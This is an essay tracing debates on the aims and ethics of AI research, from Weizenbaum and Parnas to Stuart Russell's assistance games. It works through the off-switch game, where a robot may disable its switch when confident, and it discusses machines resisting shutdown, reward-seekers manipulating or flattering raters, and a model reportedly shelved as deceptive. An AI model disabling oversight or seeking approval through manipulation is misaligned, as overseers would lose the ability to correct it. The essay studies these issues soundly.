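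In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He also said that some research should not take place at all. The education researcher Downes highlights two kinds of work that Weizenbaum thought scientists should reject. The first is work that would disgust any civilized person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The second is work that will plainly have irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition.

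McCarthy circulated a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in 1976 and published it in *Physics Today* the following January. He complained that Weizenbaum called hypotheses and experiments "obscene" without showing that they were dangerous or would fail. He thought the public should decide about computer psychiatry by weighing its benefits and drawbacks once a program could do it. Until then, he thought, scientists had a duty to follow the truth wherever it led.

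The two men also answered each other directly. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that he had set any limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He feared that a patient who confided in a machine would come to see himself as a mere object. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people, but Weizenbaum pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. McCarthy was calling the operation a failure by medicine's own standard because of the harm it did. People who make safety a goal of AI want to judge harmful AI systems the same way, but McCarthy did not apply the idea to research.

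If patients who used Colby's program had recovered as often as those who saw a psychiatrist, McCarthy would have accepted it once it passed the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects. Weizenbaum would still have objected, because he thought its success would teach people a false and degrading idea of what they are. McCarthy thought a field could go wrong in its assumptions or applications, but not in trying to find out whether a machine can do something, while Weizenbaum thought the aim itself could be wrong. But Weizenbaum did not say that a program with a bad aim would be bad computer science, so his view amounts to a strict limit on research and does not change the field's standard of success.

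McCarthy made the stronger case in the argument about Weizenbaum's tests. He asked how a graduate student could be sure of not committing an obscenity, and Weizenbaum's book offers the student little guidance except his own disgust, which is unreliable. Researchers have since connected monkeys' brains to computers, and the work led to implants that let paralyzed people move a cursor. The test of irreversible and unforeseeable effects is too broad, since the printing press and the telephone would have failed it.

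The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made a similar point in a more sympathetic review, *Weizenbaum book* (1976). He agreed that machines able to interpret speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but thought they might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous. Both predictions were sound, as speech recognition now captions conversations for deaf people and also helps intelligence agencies search recorded calls.

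But McCarthy's own policy postpones the question until a working program exists. By then it is too late to decide not to invent it, and there are probably companies selling it and people who depend on it. Many people now turn to chatbots for therapy and companionship, and psychotherapists are only beginning to ask how that affects patients. McCarthy also worried that once people call research obscene, somebody will propose to stop it by force or by law. That is a reason to use the word carefully, but it does not show that every research aim is morally acceptable.

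Some readers thought McCarthy should not have reviewed Weizenbaum's book. Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, wrote to *Physics Today* that the review was "a clear case of letting the wolf tend the sheep", since the book criticized McCarthy's research. Greenberger added that Weizenbaum had attacked AI researchers not only on moral grounds but also as poor scientists, because they denied in advance that people had any quality a computer could not model.

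### Parnas and missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a system of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Computers would have to run it because no person could follow thousands of warheads and decoys in the few minutes available. In 1985 the organization in charge of SDI appointed a panel to advise on the software, at a fee of $1,000 a day. One member, David Parnas, was a leading software engineer who had long advised the US Navy and had no objection to military work. He resigned that June and explained why in a series of short essays, which *American Scientist* published.

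Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavy load and assume it will bear lighter ones, because a small change in load makes only a small change in strain. But one wrong character in a program can change everything it does. Engineers also cannot test every case, because a program with just 300 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

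Ordinary programs become dependable because people use them, find the faults and fix them. Parnas pointed out that this could not happen with SDI. Its programmers would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and could not rehearse a full attack. The first real test would be a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could correct a mistake. He thought that none of the remedies others hoped for would be enough, including AI and mathematical proofs that programs are correct. Proofs would not help because nobody knew what to specify.

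He also argued on strategic grounds that the United States could not give up its own missiles for a shield it did not trust, and that the Soviet Union, unable to count on the shield failing, would build more missiles to get through it.

The other members of the panel disagreed. In their December 1985 report, they criticized the contractors' proposed designs but concluded that the software was feasible if the system consisted of many loosely connected parts that could work and be tested separately. This answers part of Parnas's argument about size, though testing each part still does not show how the whole system would perform in an attack that nobody has seen. The United States never built the system Reagan had described, so the disagreement was not settled in practice.

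Parnas's objection, unlike Weizenbaum's, should matter even to people who wanted a missile shield, as McCarthy did. McCarthy held in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) that SDI research made nuclear war less likely and would increase the number of survivors, and that Weizenbaum had no business criticizing the researchers morally unless he addressed that opinion. Parnas could accept McCarthy's aim and still call the system bad engineering because nobody could rely on it for protection, so in this case safety was part of the field's own standard of success.

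Parnas recalled that some colleagues privately doubted the missile shield would work but took the money anyway, saying that the government would spend it regardless and that useful computer science would come of it. He considered this unprofessional because he thought professionals have to ask whether a task benefits society and whether they are solving the real problem, and cannot leave those questions to the funder. His colleagues' excuse is often partly true, since military budgets did produce good research. But a researcher who takes money to work on a shield also supports the claim that one is possible.

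People with such doubts could join Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It grew out of an electronic mailing list that computer scientists at Xerox's Palo Alto research center started in 1981 because they feared a computer fault might set off a nuclear war. In October 1985, its Boston chapter and an MIT laboratory held a debate on SDI in which Parnas and Weizenbaum faced two members of the panel. CPSR later took up privacy, civil liberties and the effects of computers on work. In 1990 and 1991, its members helped organize protests against Lotus MarketPlace, a set of compact discs with data on about 120 million Americans, and the companies behind the product withdrew it.

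Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) could embarrass a company or brief a journalist, but it controlled no grants, journals or conferences. Its successes mostly concerned how people used computers. It dissolved in 2013, and Moshe Vardi has since called on computer scientists to revive the movement, writing in Communications of the ACM.

### The ACM code

ACM, the largest professional society in computing, wrote its first ethical guidelines in 1966. They dealt mostly with honesty and fairness towards employers, clients and colleagues, but also included regard for the public's welfare. ACM's 1972 code added disciplinary rules, and its last canon was that members should use their skills to advance human welfare. In 1992 ACM rewrote the code as 24 short imperatives and moved this duty to the beginning. The first imperative was to contribute to society and human well-being,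 and the second was to avoid harm.

The current version, which ACM adopted in 2018, keeps that order and is based on the understanding that "the public good is always the primary consideration". It states that people can cause harm while carrying out their assigned duties, as the engineers of Wiener's bottle factory do, and it requires those responsible to undo or reduce the harm as far as they can. It also calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. It covers students and teachers as well as working programmers, so it applies to a doctoral student writing a paper on face recognition.

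The student can ignore it fairly safely, however. ACM can investigate complaints, expel members, and bar people from its conferences and journals. But nobody needs a license from ACM to do research, as a surgeon needs one to operate, and many AI researchers are not members. According to Communications of the ACM, ACM's special interest group on AI sponsors none of the major AI conferences or journals, and there is a general sense that ACM "lost" AI many years ago. Industrial researchers also answer to employers who mostly want profit. In practice, a researcher risks much less by breaking the duty to serve the public good than by plagiarizing a paragraph.

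A code might still work by persuasion. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision about software. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, and found no effect on what people decided. This result gives no support to the hope that researchers will act differently because a professional society has published the right statement. But the experiment tested only a single reminder and hypothetical choices, so it does not rule out that years of teaching the code would change how people think.

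### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

By then a few writers outside mainstream AI had begun to worry about machines much more capable than Samuel's. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the worry to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a safe machine of this kind, and the institute later turned to the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligent system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. His example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but the system also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because being switched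 off would mean fewer paperclips.

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, set up a panel in 2008 to consider such possibilities and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Nearly all of its roughly two dozen members were established AI researchers, among them Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part. The panel divided into groups on long-term concerns, on disruptive advances in the nearer future, and on ethical and legal problems. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organizers chose to recall the biologists' meeting there in 1975.

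In its interim report that August, the panel was skeptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. It took nearer-term problems more seriously, such as criminals using AI, legal liability when machines act on their own, and people's reactions to programs that imitate human feelings. Such reactions to ELIZA had troubled Weizenbaum. The panel recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, so that they would surprise their makers less often. It also suggested that AI researchers explain to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely.

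The skepticism was reasonable in 2009, because AI systems still struggled to recognize everyday objects in photographs. But the panel relied on its members' predictions, which none of them could test, and people who have built their careers in a field are not neutral judges of whether it is dangerous. The panel could have doubted the intelligence explosion and still asked researchers to say what their systems might do to people. The biologists had left Asilomar with rules for their experiments, but the AI researchers did not ask anyone to stop an experiment, hold back a paper or change how papers were judged.

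## The proposal to change the goal of AI, 2014 to 2019

Five years after the AAAI panel reported, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed changing what AI researchers count as success. He and Peter Norvig of Google had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, so many of the people he hoped to persuade had learned the subject from it.

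He made the proposal in an online discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier had argued that AI techniques were useful, but that stories about machines taking over the world resembled a religion and distracted people from practical dangers. He added that if cheap drones began killing people, it would hardly matter whether terrorists or an algorithm controlled them.

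Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", took its title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell worried that machines might make excellent decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not that they might become conscious or evil. In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute republished, he concluded that the right response was "to change the goals of the field itself", from "pure intelligence" to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

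### From the machine's objectives to ours

Russell's argument begins with the definition of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he traces it to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. Mathematicians and economists later made this precise by defining a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected value. Most AI researchers adopted the same idea, considering a machine more intelligent the better it is at choosing actions likely to achieve its goals. Russell calls this the standard model. People supply the objective, such as winning at chess, and the machine works out how to achieve it.

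Russell had done as much as anyone to establish the definition of AI in terms of rational action. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, presented search, planning and game playing as special cases of rational action. He had also already revised the definition once, proposing in the late 1980s and early 1990s that the field aim for the best program a given machine can run. He made this proposal because no computer can work out the perfectly rational move even in chess, as he explains in *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017). Russell thus treated the definition of AI as something researchers could change when it led them to work on the wrong problem.

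The next step in the argument is that a machine can succeed by the standard definition and still cause a disaster. Russell pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system might divide 100 units of water a day between a factory, which gets x, and a town, which gets 100 − x. If the objective counts only the factory's output, and output rises with x, the best plan is x = 100, which leaves the town with nothing. A less capable system might have stopped at x = 60 because it failed to find anything better, leaving the town 40 units. The more capable system therefore does the town more harm, although nobody designed either system to harm it.

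Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off. Russell takes this point from the researcher Steve Omohundro and adds his own example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

Russell cites social media as a present-day case. Companies program their recommendation algorithms to maximize clicks, and he argues that the algorithms learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict, which may add to political extremism. His evidence for this is thin, since his reference is a magazine article he co-wrote. The case does show what he means by a wrong objective, because the algorithms could add to extremism without anyone at the companies wanting it.

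Russell thinks the mistake was to apply a definition that suits people to machines. People have a right to pursue their own objectives, but machines do not, so a sensible definition of AI "would have machines pursuing our objectives". Since nobody can write those objectives down completely, the machine has to work for them without being sure what they are. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) turns this into three principles:

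- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
- At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- The machine's ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

The system in charge of Wiener's bottle factory succeeds by the old definition but fails by Russell's. Russell judged AI by whether it does what it is for, as McCarthy had judged lobotomy. This makes safety a goal of the field in the full sense. In 2019 he called the standard model "simply bad engineering", a complaint about competence as much as ethics.

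The word "provably" puzzled some people. In a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell admitted that putting it next to "human values" was deliberately provocative. He thought that some values might always remain mysterious, but that one could hope to prove that a machine which had learned the basics would not be very harmful. He later stated the aim more carefully in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he claims proofs only for simple cases, under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

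### A letter and 23 principles

The public version of the proposal was milder. On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced an open letter that Russell had drafted (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time Russell and colleagues printed it in *AI Magazine*, and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and both chairs of the AAAI panel. Elon Musk, who also signed, gave money for such research, and by the end of March about 300 groups had applied for the money.

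In the letter, Russell and colleagues called the new aim a significant expansion of a field that had so far been neutral about purposes. Because an expansion did not require existing work to change, a researcher who worked only on lowering error rates could sign, continue that work, and welcome other people's study of the consequences. LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, both signed, and four years later Russell criticized them among other skeptics. The letter was popular partly because it did not include Russell's more radical claim that the field's existing goal was a mistake.

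The research paper that accompanied the letter was more specific. Russell and colleagues divided the work for computer scientists into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against attackers, and control, meaning the ability to correct a system that is already running. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt would pass verification but fail on validity.

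The agenda also covered unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the law. The paper noted that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than gratitude for the lives saved. It also argued that even a small chance of machines that surpass people justifies a modest budget for research on making them safe, just as a household buys fire insurance although its home will probably never burn down.

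The stronger claim came up again in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and others to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel in 2009. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the participants arrived at a set of principles. The organizers collected opinions from earlier reports on AI, condensed them into a list, and revised it after surveying the people they had invited. At the meeting, small groups proposed changes, sometimes producing several rival versions of one principle. The organizers then polled everybody on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

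The first principle is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Conn, who wrote about the principles for the institute, says the other 22 derive from it. It doesn't include the words "as well as", so read literally, it gives all AI research a single goal.

The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that the principle does not define "beneficial". Susan Craw, an AI researcher at Robert Gordon University, agreed with the principle but found "undirected" strange. She told Conn that it might be better to speak of beneficial research, which she thought was better defined. The drafting method probably encouraged vagueness, because a version that named who should benefit, or which kinds of research should stop, would have had trouble reaching 90% agreement. The face recognition researchers could sincerely endorse the principle with lost children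 in mind, and so could a critic concerned about demonstrators.

Not everyone who signed the principles fully agreed with them. Dan Weld of the University of Washington supported a principle against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. According to TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles*, thousands of researchers later signed the principles, and California endorsed them in 2018. Neither the signatures nor the endorsement required anyone to do anything differently.

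### The off-switch game

Russell's redefinition matters only if it changes the problems researchers work on. The clearest evidence that it does comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a mathematical study that Russell co-wrote.

The game has two players, a robot and a person, and the robot's payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to the person. The robot could do something for the person, such as booking an expensive trip, but is unsure whether the person would want it. It has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the plan or press the switch.

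Suppose that the trip is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−10) = 2.

If the robot waits, and the person judges correctly, good trips go ahead and bad ones do not. Waiting is then worth

0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. The extra 4 comes from the bad trips the person prevents, since 0.4 · 10 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

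The standard model requires a definite objective, which the robot would have if it were told that the trip is worth the average, 2. Acting at once would then yield 2. Waiting would yield 2 if the person agreed and 0 if the person pressed the switch, so the switch could only lower the robot's payoff. In most textbook problems, replacing an uncertain objective with its average changes nothing, and Russell suspects that this is one reason researchers neglected such uncertainty for so long. But the replacement is valid only if the machine cannot learn more about the objective, and in this game it can learn more from the person's decision.

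Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability q, whether the trip is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 · (1 − q) · 10 + 0.4 · q · (−10) = 6 − 10q.

This falls below 2 once q exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better to ignore the person. More generally, let p be the robot's probability that the trip is good, with p at least one half. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10q, so waiting is better only if

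q < 1 − p.

When the stakes are equal, the robot should defer only while the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. For example, a robot that is 99% sure has no reason to defer to someone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions.

A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off. But the same inequality can also lead a machine to ignore the switch when it is 99% sure and mistaken. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes the result as a fine balance, in which a useful robot's uncertainty about what the person wants has to suit how rational the person is. Making the robot doubt everything does not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want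 is useless. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

The model also leaves out other ways the robot could learn what the person wants. The paper acknowledges that if the robot had them, it might do best to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then make its own decision.

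Even so, the game gives "safety as a goal of the field" a precise meaning. An off switch is an extra that designers have to add separately under the standard model. Under Russell's definition, a robot that disables the switch scores 2 when it could have scored 6, so the field would count it as worse AI. The theorem does not show how to give a real system the aim that the robot in the game has from the start.

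### Overpopulation on Mars

Many AI researchers thought that Russell was worrying too early. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, compared the fear of superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He added that companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, so the situation was more like moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

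Russell accepts that a warning can come too early. In *Defining Intelligence* he imagines a health and safety officer forbidding fire to the people who have just discovered it, because it will cause global warming. He says that a million years ago would have been too soon for such a warning, but that about a century ago would have been the right time to develop wind and solar power alongside oil-burning engines. The example supports his case less than he thinks, because in 2015 nobody could say which of the two situations AI was in.

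Weld raised a harder objection, that talk of superhuman machines distracted people from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists who use AI. Russell answers that even fairly simple machines need to understand what people want. A household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat for dinner would ruin its manufacturer, so companies have a strong financial reason to solve the problem. But if they do, a skeptic can ask why the whole field has to change its goal. Customers are much less likely to punish a company for harming strangers, or for recommendations that keep them clicking, than for a robot that kills their cat, so Russell's argument from profit is weak in those cases.

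Events have since weakened the argument from remoteness, so anyone who wants to reject Russell's proposal now needs a different reason. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways.

### Whose objectives?

If machines are to pursue "our" objectives, somebody has to decide what the machines should do when people want different things. In the 2015 interview, Russell called this an intrinsic problem and suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing when people's values conflict. He also expected a "values industry" to develop around the question.

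Russell rejects the idea that engineers would choose one set of values and install it in every machine. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, once compared the effort to align AI with the Tower of Babel. He reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell thought the comparison oversimplified what alignment researchers do. In Russell's design, the machine starts with no values of its own and learns what each person prefers. Russell jokes that a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances.

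This is a good answer to people who fear that Californian engineers will impose their tastes on the world. It doesn't settle what the machine should do once it has correctly learned everybody's preferences. Suppose that an action is worth +10 to one person and −8 to another. A machine that adds the two figures will act, but one that protects whoever stands to lose most will not. The machine cannot learn which rule is right by watching the two people for longer. Nor can it learn that way whether one person's 10 is on the same scale as the other's 8, a problem that economists and philosophers have argued about for decades.

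Russell lists these among the open problems. He adds that some people are evil, and suggests screening out their preferences with a test borrowed from Kant. The test would rule out values that would leave everybody badly off if everybody held them, such as giving no weight to anyone else's well-being. It might exclude a sadist, but it would hardly exclude a police chief and a demonstrator who both care about other people but disagree about face recognition at protests.

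The face recognition paper is hard to judge by the new definition, because a system could understand the police perfectly, defer to them at every step and still harm the people in the crowd. Russell says in a footnote to *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that surveillance and autonomous weapons are serious matters but outside his subject. His principle refers to human preferences in general, which include the demonstrators', but most of the mathematics concerns one robot and one person. Without an agreed rule for weighing people's preferences against each other, a reviewer cannot use the definition to decide whether the paper succeeds.

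### Research without a single purpose

A researcher might also object that a science has no single purpose to change. Russell himself describes the traditional goal of AI as understanding the principles behind intelligent behavior and building them into machines. His redefinition fits the work of building machines, but it is less clear what it means for someone who studies why a learning algorithm works on data it wasn't trained on. That person is studying mathematics and may never give a machine an objective.

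Russell has mostly answered a different objection, that nobody can control research. In 2014 he wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulating basic research, which he thought infeasible and misdirected. He later argued that scientists could restrain themselves if they had to, and cited as proof the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where he claimed biologists had decided not to engineer human beings. That is a poor example, because the organizers had kept the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. The biologists did agree on precautions for laboratory work, which supports a more limited version of his point.

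He preferred to compare AI with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of the subject. A fusion theorist can still study plasma for its own sake while the programme as a whole aims at a reactor that can contain it. On this reading, the proposal leaves room for curiosity. It is then a claim about research programmes, so it gives a reviewer no reason to reject a sound theorem because its author had no benefit in mind.

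### What became of the proposal

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project gave Russell more than $5.5 million for a Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, according to the Future of Life Institute. The first chapter of the fourth edition of his textbook, published in 2020, warns students that the standard model is probably wrong in the long run. The response was slower outside his own circle. A profile in Air Mail in August 2026 said that "no one much listened" until ChatGPT arrived.

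The off-switch game applied a broader framework that Russell and his colleagues had already set out, now called assistance games. In an assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is, at least in the sense of acting on it. The robot therefore has a reason to ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach. Russell had first hoped that a machine could work out what people were trying to achieve by watching them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. He came to see two flaws in that plan. The robot could adopt the person's goal as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee it would want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as usual may never show the robot where the spare beans are.

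Developers of today's language models have followed this design only in part. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, and at this stage it continues a user's text instead of following instructions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns which answers people prefer and scores the language model's answers. Developers use these scores to train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often.

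As in Russell's proposal, nobody writes the objective down, and the system learns it from what people do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) treats learning from preferences as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person acts only to give the machine information about the reward. Russell argued, however, that a reward from a human being should count only as evidence of what that person wants, because a machine that seeks the reward itself can gain by manipulating whoever gives it. In the usual training, the model learns to maximize the score itself, which is the standard model with a learned objective in place of a written one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) similarly points out that such methods optimize for approval, such as a thumbs-up, which a user may well give to a flattering answer that does them no good.

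Developers also have a practical reason for not using the full design. To play an assistance game well, a robot has to plan for everything it might later learn about the person, and researchers largely regard this calculation as intractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which the solution is easy to compute because the person's goal becomes clear after a single step. In real conversations, the goal seldom becomes clear that quickly.

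When The Information asked Russell in October 2026 about OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, he replied, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, adds that he regrets having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014. He thinks the term led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he calls unattainable. He still blames the standard model, which he says worked well enough while a robot could do little more than move around a laboratory and greet visitors.

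His regret is consistent with the 2019 principles, under which a machine may never be certain of anyone's preferences. It is harder to reconcile with the goal he originally gave the field, "provably aligned with human values".

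## Whether engineering and medicine really work that way

Russell has reworded his goal for AI more than once but kept the same two comparisons. One is with civil engineers, who just call their work building bridges. They "don't call it 'building bridges that don't fall down'", he said in a remark quoted by a commenter in the online discussion *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on*. According to 80,000 Hours, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind similarly thinks that making AI reliable is part of building it, just as keeping a bridge up is part of designing one. Russell's other comparison is with nuclear fusion. His slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* call safety an intrinsic part of the field, as containment is of fusion research, and add that this is common sense and not "Ethics of AI".

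As an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Mature fields such as bridge building and medicine include safety in what they aim at.
2. AI research resembles those fields in whatever respects make that aim right for them.
3. So AI research should include safety in its aim too.

### Containment and collapse

The fusion comparison is weaker than it seems, because researchers need containment to get any fusion at all. The fuel has to reach about 200 million degrees Celsius, according to ACEE's *Fusion Distillate* (2016), a briefing from Princeton. Magnetic fields hold the hot gas away from the reactor's walls, because if it touches them it cools and the reaction stops. Researchers would therefore work just as hard on containment even if they didn't care about the safety of people nearby. Protecting those people depends largely on radiation shielding and the handling of radioactive fuel,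 which have their own specialists.

A bridge that falls down is both useless and deadly. Russell's household robot that cooks the cat is similar, since nobody would buy one. But a bridge that carries an invading army across a river still works as a bridge, and a camera system that correctly picks out a demonstrator is also working properly. Both comparisons are about harm from things that break, so they are of little use for understanding harm from things that work.

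### Quebec and Tacoma

Even for structures that can break, intending them to hold is not enough. In August 1907 the half-built Quebec Bridge, designed to have the world's longest span, fell into the St. Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, and nobody properly recalculated the weight. Cooper let the work continue even after learning that the steel was almost a fifth heavier than the design assumed. That summer some main compression members began to bend, and an inspector went to New York to tell him. Cooper telegraphed that no more load should go on the bridge, but it fell that afternoon with the crew still on it. A royal commission blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and the designer, and added that engineers did not yet know enough about large steel columns to build such a bridge economically.

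Engineers allow for mistakes with a safety factor,

f = R/S,

where R is the load at which a part fails and S is the largest load they expect. A part that fails at 300 tonnes and should carry 100 has a factor of 3. If the load turns out to be a fifth heavier, the factor falls to 300/120 = 2.5. If the part is also a third weaker than its designer thought, it falls to 200/120, or about 1.7, and the part still holds. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) explains that steelmakers usually have very good figures for the strength of their beams, while the chance of an extreme load stays uncertain however long the records are.

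But engineers can apply a safety factor only to the loads they have thought of. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and twisted apart that November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for how a thin, flexible deck changes the airflow as it twists, which can make the wind twist it further. The official investigators found that the bridge met the standards of its day for every steady load. Wind had wrecked lighter suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but designers had come to believe that large modern ones were not at risk. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

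Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the interviewers for *Why They're Worried* (2023) that civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it". That is the norm today, but in 1940 drivers paid tolls to cross the visibly rippling deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge for four months before it collapsed.

Russell's hope for mathematical proof has the same weakness as the safety factor. He told Quanta Magazine that one might prove an air traffic control program never lets planes collide by starting from a deliberately cautious description of how planes can move. The theorem holds as long as real planes stay within that description, but at Tacoma the wind did something the designers' description did not include. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* expects even more intractable feedback in an AI system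 that learns from people, and notes that society responded to the problem in bridges by surrounding the designer with a safety culture.

### Boilers, codes and licenses

Boiler makers had something like a benchmark long before they had a safety standard. In 1884 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published rules for boiler trials so that buyers could compare performance fairly. American boilers kept exploding, several hundred times a year by the early 1900s. Since 1866 an insurance company in Hartford, Connecticut, had inspected the boilers it covered, but owners did not have to buy insurance. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. After another explosion in nearby Lynn, the state passed a law in 1907 that led to detailed rules for building boilers. Ohio followed in 1911, and manufacturers faced the prospect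 of different rules in every state. That year ASME appointed a committee to write a common code. ASME published the code in 1915, and states and cities then wrote it into law.

Engineers supplied the knowledge throughout, since legislators didn't know how thick a boiler plate should be. But an insurer and two states made safety compulsory before the engineering profession did.

The profession's ethical codes changed even later. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members that their first professional obligation was to protect a client's or employer's interests. Under a joint code of 1947, engineers were to have due regard for public safety. The council behind that code did not make the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount" until 1974. The ACM code now gives the public good the same rank in computing.

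Licensing often followed disasters too, though the first state law did not. Wyoming became the first American state to license engineers in 1907, because unqualified people were submitting bad surveys for water rights. California began to register civil engineers in 1929, the year after the St. Francis Dam broke and killed more than 400 people, and Texas passed its law in 1937, months after a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school. An engineer who approves unsafe plans can lose the right to practice. Yet most American engineers have no license, since most states exempt people who design products for a manufacturer. Of all engineers, these are the most like AI researchers at companies in their position.

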